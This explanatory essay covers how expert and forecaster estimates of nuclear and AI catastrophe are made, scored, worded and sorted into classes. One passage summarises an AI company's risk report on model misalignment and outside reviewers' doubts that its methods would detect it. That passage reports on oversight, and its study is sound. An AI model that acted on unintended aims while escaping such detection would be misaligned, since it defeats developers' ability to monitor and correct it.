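Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed far more nuclear specialists, asking 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public said 10%. Participants typically spent nine hours on the study's two questionnaires.

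*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, run between September and November 2025. Experts rated whichever of 24 kinds of risk they knew about, dividing 100 points for each among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, falling to 12% with practical, affordable safeguards. Even with those safeguards, the estimates for all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

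A reader could easily conclude that experts now consider AI far more dangerous than nuclear war. But the studies asked about different events.

| Study | What counted as a catastrophe | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, nuclear | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | To 2100 | Medians of 4% and 8% |
| 2022 tournament, AI | The same | To 2100 | Medians of 2.13% and 12% |
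| Williams and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths | To 2045 | Medians of 1% and 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, weapons and cyberattacks | More than 1 million deaths, or losses above $100 billion, or comparable social harm | To 2030 | Mean of 21% |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the death threshold in the Delphi study. That study also counted events that killed no one, such as a wave of cybercrime that cost $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

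For AI catastrophe by 2030, the tournament's specialists gave 0.35%. Most of the gap between that and 21% probably comes from the definition of catastrophe. Some comes from comparing a mean with the tournament's median, and some may reflect AI progress between 2022 and 2025. Selection could also have raised the 21%, since people could nominate themselves and rated only the risks in their own specialities. Readers also can't combine the 18 results to get the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030. That probability would be 85% if the catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they did not ask for the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

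Comparing definitions can also reveal that forecasts are inconsistent. Any nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people, so the smaller threshold must be at least as likely to be crossed. Yet Williams and colleagues calculate that the 2022 superforecasters' median for the larger disaster by 2050 amounts to 0.063% a year, while the other superforecasters' 1% for the smaller one by 2045 is only about 0.05% a year. The two groups answered two years apart and may have had different members, so this doesn't show that any forecaster contradicted themselves. But if raising the death toll eightyfold doesn't lower the estimate, the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish the two thresholds.

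People find it hard to express small probabilities. In a survey of the public alongside the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as "one in a million", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who are more used to probabilities. Nobody had tested how much weaker, and even a tenfold difference would be larger than the gap between superforecasters and AI specialists.

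Experts and superforecasters in the 2024 survey differed fivefold on the size of the risk but nearly agreed on how much of it policy could remove. The survey asked what would happen if governments adopted six policies together, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and reviews of safeguards against accidental launch. The median expert thought this would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut it by 42%. For a ministry deciding whether to pay for the network, that agreement is more useful than either group's estimate of the total risk.

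### Scoring the forecasts that have come due

Forecasters improve when they find out quickly that they were wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and early signs of the distant outcome are hard to find. The 2022 tournament therefore included many short-range questions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

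A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI specialists 8.6%. Those forecasts would score 0.95 and 0.84. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and specialists gave 24.6%.

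Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts had generally expected faster change, which helped them on AI and hurt them on clean energy. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters said $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, experts and superforecasters did not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was substantially more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

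Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress on all four measures. Superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the score that models reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 7.2% to the score on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects. Specialists did better, with 21.4% and 25%, and came closest on the reading test QuALITY, with 43.5%. Misjudging the speed of AI progress would produce nearly all of these misses, so they are not independent. They are good evidence that forecasters misjudged that speed, but weaker evidence about their judgement in general.

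Very few studies have followed forecasts over decades. Tetlock and colleagues scored predictions that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which national borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, specialists did clearly better, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for generalists (lower is better). On borders, expertise gave no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and accuracy fell 2.5 times as fast over longer periods as it did on nuclear weapons.

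So long-range skill can exist, at least where change is slow and specialists know what drives it, but the evidence is thin. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, and the researchers had picked subjects that gave forecasters a fair chance. The scale also ran in steps of ten percentage points, which could not work for a study of extinction, because participants had to round any chance below 10% to zero or 10%. Nearly two-thirds of all answers were zero.

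The same specialists also forecast nuclear war. On average they gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, compared with 18% from the non-specialists, and they scored better because no war occurred. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a war between 1997 and 2007 would have given the specialists a worse Brier score than the non-specialists, 0.85 compared with 0.73. The specialists' better record on this question therefore depends on a single run of history, which might have been lucky. The two groups gave nearly the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years ahead, around 30% and 40%, so even a reader who trusts the specialists more would reach about the same estimate for the period to 2097.

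### What a good record shows about 2100

A good record on short-range questions shows that a person can turn evidence into probabilities without being swayed by a vivid story, which most people can't do. It is much weaker evidence that the person can estimate the risk of extinction by 2100. In the scored tournament data, accuracy on the 38 questions had no significant relationship with any view about long-term risk.

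Waiting longer will do little to show which group forecasts better. The tournament's superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, and the specialists put it at 0.02%. If humanity is still here in 2031, both groups will score almost perfectly. By Bayes' theorem, survival would favour the superforecasters' figure by a factor of 1.0002, which would move someone undecided between the two from 50% to 50.005% confidence in that figure.

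Testers could instead collect many unrelated events that a forecaster calls very unlikely and count how often they happen. This test needs many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1 in 1,000 chance. If those probabilities are right, there is a 74% chance that none of the events will happen, but even if the true chance of each is 1 in 100, there is still a 5% chance that none will. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions of all kinds. Even accurate forecasts on 300 questions about elections and exchange rates would be only surrogate evidence about a catastrophe whose causes nobody has seen operate.

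The misses on AI progress are more informative, because the long-range estimates depend on how fast AI advances. In a survey after the tournament, participants said how they would change their estimates if AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the economy as profoundly, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Someone who thinks recent progress has made such AI by 2070 close to certain therefore has reason to multiply the superforecasters' figure by about four. But the specialists' estimate on the same assumption is still six times as high, so the superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress cannot be the main cause of the disagreement.

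An assessment like the Lancet Commission's should run its calculation with both the superforecasters' and the specialists' figures, and show where the choice changes the conclusion. The scoring does not support choosing the superforecasters for their record or the specialists for their knowledge. The figures should also be recent, and those from 2022 no longer are.

### Language models as panelists

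Language models could make it much cheaper to keep such estimates up to date. Lorenz and Fritz ran the whole Delphi procedure with models, using five copies of a model in different professional roles and a sixth to act as facilitator and summarise the arguments without names between rounds. An analyst can repeat such a panel whenever new evidence arrives, or leave out one piece of evidence to see how much the answer depended on it.

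The researchers first tested the panels on known results, the share of tasks that various AI systems complete in three cybersecurity benchmarks. Each panel saw the results of all the systems but one and estimated the missing one. The two strongest models were off by about five percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the panels lost nearly all their accuracy, so they had been using knowledge about the systems and not just patterns in the numbers.

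The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies. When answers differed systematically in a ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz read the written reasoning and found that one instruction was ambiguous. With clearer wording, the panels gave consistent estimates. Human panels also misread questions, but reconvening them to find out is expensive.

These results are weakest on the kinds of questions that matter most for long-range assessment. The models' forecasts differed most from those of human panels on distant events and on open-ended counts, such as the number of future attacks. Their plausible ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

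Asking one model to play five roles is also not equivalent to asking five experts. Averaging five people's answers reduces the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent and similar in size, but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Copies of a model learned from the same text, so their errors are probably highly correlated, which makes agreement among them a poor reason for confidence. Their agreement with human experts may also come partly from those experts' writing being in the training text.

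AI models can also enter ordinary forecasting contests. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) continually generates new questions about future events, so that no model can have seen the answers in training, and compares models with superforecasters. *The copier line*, which analyses the results, concludes that the best models are roughly level with superforecasters. It also finds that, of 527 entries from models that had been shown prediction-market prices, 437 scored significantly worse than they would have by copying the price. For extinction by 2100 there is no reliable price to copy, and nobody can score a model's estimate, or a person's, in time to use the result.

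## Wording uncertainty so that readers understand it

Committees usually report probabilities in words. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff told him that he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent (1964) describes in *Words of Estimative Probability* how he then tried to give such phrases fixed meanings.

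### Three scales

Kent and a colleague first listed eleven phrases and assigned odds to each. They abandoned that scheme because their evidence was too poor to support such fine distinctions, which readers would not have noticed anyway. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands, each with a central figure and a margin. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take 12%.

The idea took decades to catch on. American agencies adopted common analytic standards from 2007, and *Review War and Chance*, a book review published by the CIA, describes printing lists of such terms as routine since then. The current American list is in ICD 203, an ODNI directive that requires analysts to state likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has its own list, which Mastrandrea, Field and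 colleagues (2010) set out in a guidance note for IPCC authors.

| Kent | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| No separate term | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
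| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| No separate term | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

Kent's bands leave gaps, so no phrase covers a 15% chance, while the American bands meet end to end. The IPCC's bands overlap because "unlikely" strictly means any probability up to 33%, which includes the range for "very unlikely".

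None of the scales was made for rare catastrophes. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI falls below the lowest band on both Kent's scale and the American one. On the IPCC's scale it is "exceptionally unlikely", but so is one chance in a billion, so a panel has to give a number if it wants readers to see the difference.

### How each scale treats confidence

Kent's margins give the range of odds that a phrase covers, not the quality of the evidence. His system therefore uses the same wording for a well-supported 75% and a guess of 75%. He did reserve the word "possible" for events whose odds an analyst could not estimate. It was to mean only that something was neither certain nor impossible, and no adjective could go with it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

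ICD 203 requires analysts to state both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. They also have to explain what makes them uncertain, such as how much information they have and how old it is. These explanations are useful when analysts give them, but the directive has no numerical scale for confidence, so one team's "high confidence" may mean the same as another's "moderate".

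The IPCC has the most developed method for wording uncertainty. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings combine into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. For the chance that nuclear weapons will kill ten million people by 2045, the evidence is limited and the median specialist's estimate is five times the median superforecaster's, so confidence would be low or very low. Agreement is the less reliable of the two ratings, because teams that share sources can also share errors.

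The IPCC has not always kept confidence separate from likelihood. Its 2007 reports defined "very high confidence" as at least a nine in ten chance of being correct, which made confidence another word for likelihood. The 2010 guidance dropped those numbers, but in the 2014 report on climate impacts, a likelihood term given without a confidence level still implied high or very high confidence. That convention works in a field with many measurements and models. If a nuclear panel followed it and wrote "very unlikely" without adding "low confidence", it would be claiming strong evidence that it did not have.

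### What readers make of the words

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, reported a survey that found general agreement about what "probable" and some of its equivalents mean, but much disagreement about other terms. Later experiments tested whether definitions help.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They tended to put "very likely" below 90% and "very unlikely" above 10%, even when they could consult the official definitions. In later work, Budescu and his colleagues found that interpretations also varied with people's politics and their views on climate change.

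*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), by the same researchers, repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages. Some people saw only the IPCC's terms, and others saw each term with its numerical range beside it. The second group came closer to the intended meanings and distinguished better between the terms. The pattern was much the same in every language.

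Numerical ranges also help readers more when they appear beside the terms they define. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, tested the American terms on 924 people. One group saw the range in brackets after each term, a second could click to open the full table, a third could hover over a term to see its range, and a fourth got no help. On average, 66% of interpretations matched the standard when the range was in the sentence, compared with 32% without help. Clicking and hovering brought no substantial improvement, so a glossary at the back of a report, which some of Kent's supporters had wanted, is probably little use to most readers. Even with the range in the sentence, about a third of interpretations fell outside it.

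Readers tend to take verbal terms for probability as closer to 50% than the author meant. Most probabilities in long-range assessments are small, so readers will tend to overestimate the danger when they see "very unlikely". Giving a small chance in two forms, such as "0.4%, or about 1 in 250", may help, because people answered very differently in percentages and in odds in the survey alongside the 2022 tournament. But the experiments on verbal terms did not test chances that small.

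### Phrases without a number

At the launch of the Lancet Commission's report, Kanem spoke of a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century". Taken literally, this rules out only a probability of zero. The chance could be one in a trillion or 99%, and no future event could prove the statement wrong. It also cannot explain the commission's ranking, because asteroids pose a non-zero risk too and the commission left them out.

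The press had to put this into ordinary English. Anderson's article appeared under the headline "Is the World Ending? A Lancet Commission Says Maybe", and a caption said the commission put the odds at "non-zero", which doesn't indicate how large they are. In the text, Anderson asked how small the chance was and gave the 0.4% and 3% figures. Euronews wrote that AI "may" end humanity, and bdnews24.com that the two threats "could" endanger its survival. Both wordings are accurate by Kent's definitions, since he lists "may" and "could" as synonyms of "possible". But he also noticed that in everyday speech "possible" suggests a low but substantial chance, below 20%, 30% or 40%. A reader who pictured 20% would be imagining a chance fifty times the superforecasters' 0.4%. Cribb's headline called extinction "now possible", which also suggested that something had recently changed.

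"Cannot be ruled out" describes the evidence someone has, so how informative it is depends on how hard anyone tried to rule the thing out. AI companies had run tests before they wrote that they could not rule out their models giving meaningful help to novices building biological weapons. Without a test, the phrase means no more than "possible". Authors can usually improve it by giving the highest probability the evidence still allows. For example, eighty years without a nuclear war cannot rule out a risk of 2% a year, but they make a risk of 10% a year very hard to believe.

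"Extinction potential" describes only the worst harm a threat could do. Asteroids have it, and so does nuclear war if enough smoke reaches the stratosphere. The phrase is a fair label for severity, which is how the commission used the idea in its top layer. But it misleads readers who take it as a forecast, an easy mistake because "potential" can also mean "likely future".

In decision analysis, "deeply uncertain" describes situations in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put into it. An author who uses the term this way is not choosing among several possible futures. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the phrase from the *International AI Safety Report*, which applied it to the overall course of AI. The report said that progress by 2030 could level off, slow, continue or speed up sharply,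 and it gave no odds for these four paths. Not every danger from AI is equally uncertain, since the same report found clear evidence of harm from criminal use.

"Too early to quantify" means that the author has no estimate and implies that one will be possible later. The author should explain what is missing. The Lancet Commission left out mirror life on the grounds that it was too early to quantify. An author can also make a partial judgement. The same AI safety report described it as too soon to assess AI's effect on jobs definitively, but identified junior writing and translation posts as the most at risk.

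### Low risk on weak evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the dangers from the AI company's own models. One section covered misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that section in October. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its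 methods would have detected a higher risk.

That last doubt is the most damaging. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the risk was low should raise that only to 54% after learning of the verdict. The verdict may well be true, but it would provide hardly any evidence that the risk is low.

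The reviewers also had limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A reviewer can also have more confidence in a conclusion than in the report meant to support it. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report on a different danger, that models might automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and for counting one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

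By August Anthropic rated this danger "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the document, notes that the company now gave this rating with "noticeably less conviction", because models had reached the top of its best tests. A reader who looked only at the rating would have missed this. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

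In its section on misalignment, Anthropic calls one severe, undetected form "very unlikely" and supports this with four claims, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can justify a stronger conclusion if they are largely independent. But "somewhat unlikely" is on none of the three scales, so readers need Anthropic's own definition to know what it means.

Writers can report likelihood and confidence together briefly. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low. "Affirms" is a little strong for a best guess, but the heading includes both judgements.

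### The charge of false precision

One of Kent's colleagues accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes the same complaint more sharply about Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for the chance of extinction by AI. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, but most people who hear such a figure from a senior scientist will assume it is an expert estimate.

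Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to the coarse bands that common phrases convey, including the bands recommended to American analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' numbers contained information that words would have lost. *Review War and Chance* adds that Canada's intelligence assessment office experimented with numbers "to great effect".

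These results come from questions about elections and ceasefires, so they give no reason to think that anyone can tell a 0.4% chance of extinction from a 0.5% one. A panel should therefore round its figures and give a range. But a range does not meet Gold's objection, because "5% to 20%" implies as much expertise as "10%". A panel can address the objection better by saying whether the figure is one person's opinion, a survey median or a count of past events. Leaving the number out would not remove the false authority. If the same scientist had written that AI "may" kill everyone, readers would have trusted the statement just as much and learned less from it, and critics would have had nothing definite to dispute.

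If a panel has no basis for even a wide range, it should write that it cannot estimate the probability, and it should explain why. Kent complained that convention did not allow his analysts to write this, because officials would ask what the analysts were paid for.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

A panel could use the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues to rewrite a familiar kind of sentence, such as "Nuclear war remains a serious threat that cannot be ruled out in the coming decades."

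The panel first defines the event. "Nuclear war" could mean one warhead or a thousand, so the panel adopts the survey's definition of at least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons. It also replaces "the coming decades" with "before 2045". For the probability range, it uses the median superforecaster's 1% and the median specialist's 5%. These are the middle answers of two groups, so the panel must not present them as limits within which the truth almost certainly lies. Its confidence is low because the evidence is limited and the two estimates differ fivefold.

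The panel might want to add a verbal label, but here it would do harm. On the American scale, 1–5% is "almost no chance", a strange description of a risk whose expected toll is at least 100,000 to 500,000 lives. Kent saw the same problem with a 30% chance of something important, which sounds too easily dismissed if an analyst calls it "improbable". The panel therefore leaves the label out and writes:

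> The chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045 is about 1–5%. The panel has low confidence in this range. No nuclear war on that scale has happened, so the figures come from a 2024 survey in which the median superforecaster said 1% and the median nuclear specialist said 5%. Some individual answers lay outside the range.

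## Sorting threats into classes when some cannot be quantified

A government that collects dozens of such judgements usually sorts them into classes so that ministers can quickly see which threats to deal with first. The Lancet Commission chose the threats in its top layer by how much harm they could do, so nuclear war and malicious AI both went there. Other schemes sort by likelihood and harm together, by the strength of the evidence, or by the kind of knowledge that is missing, and these can put the two threats in different classes.

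### The British matrix

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a secret assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), there are 95 of them, from flooding to pandemics. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after discarding highly unlikely extremes. They score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and plot the result on a grid. The death bands below come from the previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). Besides deaths, officials also score economic damage, disruption to essential services and other effects.

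| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

Nuclear war appears on the grid as "nuclear miscalculation", in which one state strikes first because it wrongly believes another is about to attack. The scenario is a limited war that does not involve the UK or its allies. The Cabinet Office's 2023 entry, *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, describes catastrophic casualties in the region, famine, and a dramatic rise in British food prices. Yet officials rate the war's impact at 4, one class below a national power cut, because they mainly score effects in the UK.

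The 2025 edition put the scenario's likelihood at 5–25%, and the 2026 edition puts it at 1–5%. The guide mentions further evidence on state threats, but only in general terms. In April 2026, between the two editions, the Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) placed the same scenario above 25%, with medium impact. A county can reasonably expect less harm than the whole country, but the likelihood of a war between two distant states doesn't depend on which part of the country is assessing it.

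The historical record is not enough to determine which band is right. After eighty years without nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives a 5.8% chance of one in the next five years, which falls in the 5–25% band. The Jeffreys prior gives 3.0%, which falls in the band below. These figures cover any use of a nuclear weapon in war, a broader event than the register's scenario, but they show that the choice between two defensible priors can move a threat into a different band.

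The choice of period can also change a threat's class. Officials assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five, because malicious threats change faster, but they plot both on the same axis. Laplace's rule gives 2.4% over two years, so a war started by mistake would fall into a different class depending on whether officials count it as malicious.

The government does not publish a position for a nuclear attack on the UK itself. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* mentions a separate nuclear scenario in a footnote. But the London Fire Brigade's *Summary of Changes to High and Very High London Risk Register* (2025) lists a nuclear attack by a state on the UK and rates it "Very High", without giving the likelihood and impact behind that rating.

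AI has no position of its own on the grid. The UK government classes it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears away the economy, security or way of life, and leaves such risks off the grid because scoring by probability and impact suits them less well. Its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them in seven themes. AI still affects the grid indirectly, since it can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss of control over AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the science department's separate AI risk register covers it.

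"Chronic" fits AI's slow effects on jobs or public debate, but not an epidemic from a pathogen designed with AI, which would be the kind of sudden emergency the main register exists for. The government sorted the technology instead of the events it could cause, so malicious AI is spread over three lists that are hard to compare.

On each risk's own page, the register plots a dot with lines showing how far the likelihood and impact might differ from their scores, which is more than many such schemes offer. But each line combines uncertainty from the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events, so a long line could mean poor data or an unstable world. The lines are also missing from the summary grid, which is what most people look at.

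### How a matrix can rank threats backwards

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that risk matrices can mislead even when every score on them is correct. The example below shows how this can happen, using three invented threats scored with the British bands.

| Threat | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Scores (likelihood, impact) | Scores multiplied | Expected deaths |
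|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 300 | 4, 4 | 16 | 18 |
| B | 4% | 900 | 3, 4 | 12 | 36 |
| C | 4% | 10 million | 3, 5 | 15 | 400,000 |

B would kill twice as many people as A on average, but anyone using the grid would put A first, because the grid shows the two with the same impact and A with a higher likelihood. Their likelihoods differ only slightly but are in different classes because they fall on either side of the 5% boundary. Their impacts are in the same class, even though B would kill three times as many people as A if it occurred.

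C ranks lower because the top impact class has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,100 people and one that kills ten million both score 5. Many organisations multiply the two scores to get a single ranking, which also puts A above C, although C's expected deaths are about 22,000 times as high. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a military safety standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

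Cox also found that a typical matrix can compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of threats correctly and without ambiguity, sometimes fewer than one in ten. The errors are worst when the more likely threats are the less harmful ones, as with A and B. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, points out that ranking such threats at random can work better than using the matrix. Long-range assessors routinely face this problem, because frauds are much more common than wars that kill millions.

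Averaging adds another distortion. To protect secrets, the British register combines some sensitive risks and plots the average of their scores. If one attack scored 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and another scored 5 and 1, the group would appear at 3 for both, which describes neither attack.

Coarse classes do less harm if officials do not use them to divide a budget. The UK government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, so a misclassified threat may still get a suitable plan. Exact numbers would not always be better, since nobody knows the likelihood of a nuclear war to within a percentage point. But a threat's class does not show how much a safeguard would cost or how much it would help, and Cox concluded that officials should not allocate money by category.

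### Grading the evidence separately

In 2022 the US Congress ordered a different kind of assessment, which RAND researchers carried out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It has separate entries for each threat's worst consequences, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence. The entries for four of the six threats show how weakly these three things are related.

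| Threat | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weaker on when, where and with what global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
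| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

According to Willis and colleagues, a large asteroid and a nuclear war could each cause human extinction. The asteroid would rank last by likelihood but near the top by strength of evidence.

The RAND team chose not to make probabilities its main result. It expected even structured questioning of experts to fall short for a danger as new as AI, and thought that comparing such different processes by their probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal". The Lancet Commission made the opposite choice. Both groups had access to the 2022 forecasting tournament, but only the commission gave malicious AI a score. The evidence on extinction had hardly changed between the two reports, so the difference mostly reflects what each group was willing to count as an estimate.

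Willis and colleagues also charted the quality of evidence for each threat against the geographic reach of its harm. They split AI into its effects on existing dangers and "unaligned" general AI, meaning a system with wide abilities whose aims differ from what people want. They also split pandemics into natural and intentional ones, which is sensible because strong evidence about natural outbreaks helps little in judging an engineered one. But the chart omits likelihood, so a reader who sees only the chart cannot tell a threat expected once a century from one expected once in ten million years.

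A single entry for evidence is also too coarse for nuclear war. RAND's entry describes knowledge of the effects, which is fairly good for blast and burns. Knowledge of the likelihood is far worse, as the spread from negligible to above 80% makes plain, and a minister could easily take the better grade to cover both. (RAND also uses "epistemic" differently from the National Academies, for uncertainty about things nobody can know.)

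### Stirling's four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Andy Stirling, who studies how governments use scientific advice, objects in *Keep it complex* (*Nature*, 2010) to treating every gap in knowledge as a risk with a probability. He sorts problems in a grid according to whether there is a sound basis for probabilities and whether people know, and agree on, the possible outcomes.

| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
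|---|---|---|
| **Sound basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **No sound basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Road accidents and familiar diseases belong under risk. Uncertainty, in the strict sense that Stirling takes from the economist Frank Knight, means that experts can list what might happen but cannot defend any odds. Ambiguity arises when experts disagree about which options or harms to consider. Ignorance covers surprises, such as the late discovery that certain industrial chemicals, which had seemed inert and harmless, were damaging the ozone layer.

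For threats outside his "risk" category, Stirling wants advisers to present several reasonable interpretations and state the assumptions behind each. His best evidence is a comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of the studies reported a tiny margin of error or no margin at all, yet results across the 63 differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* adds that interested parties have strong incentives to pick whichever assumptions yield the number they want.

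Officials may resist advice in this form. When Stirling and his colleagues mapped advisers' conflicting views on genetically modified crops, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" for policy. But the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out.

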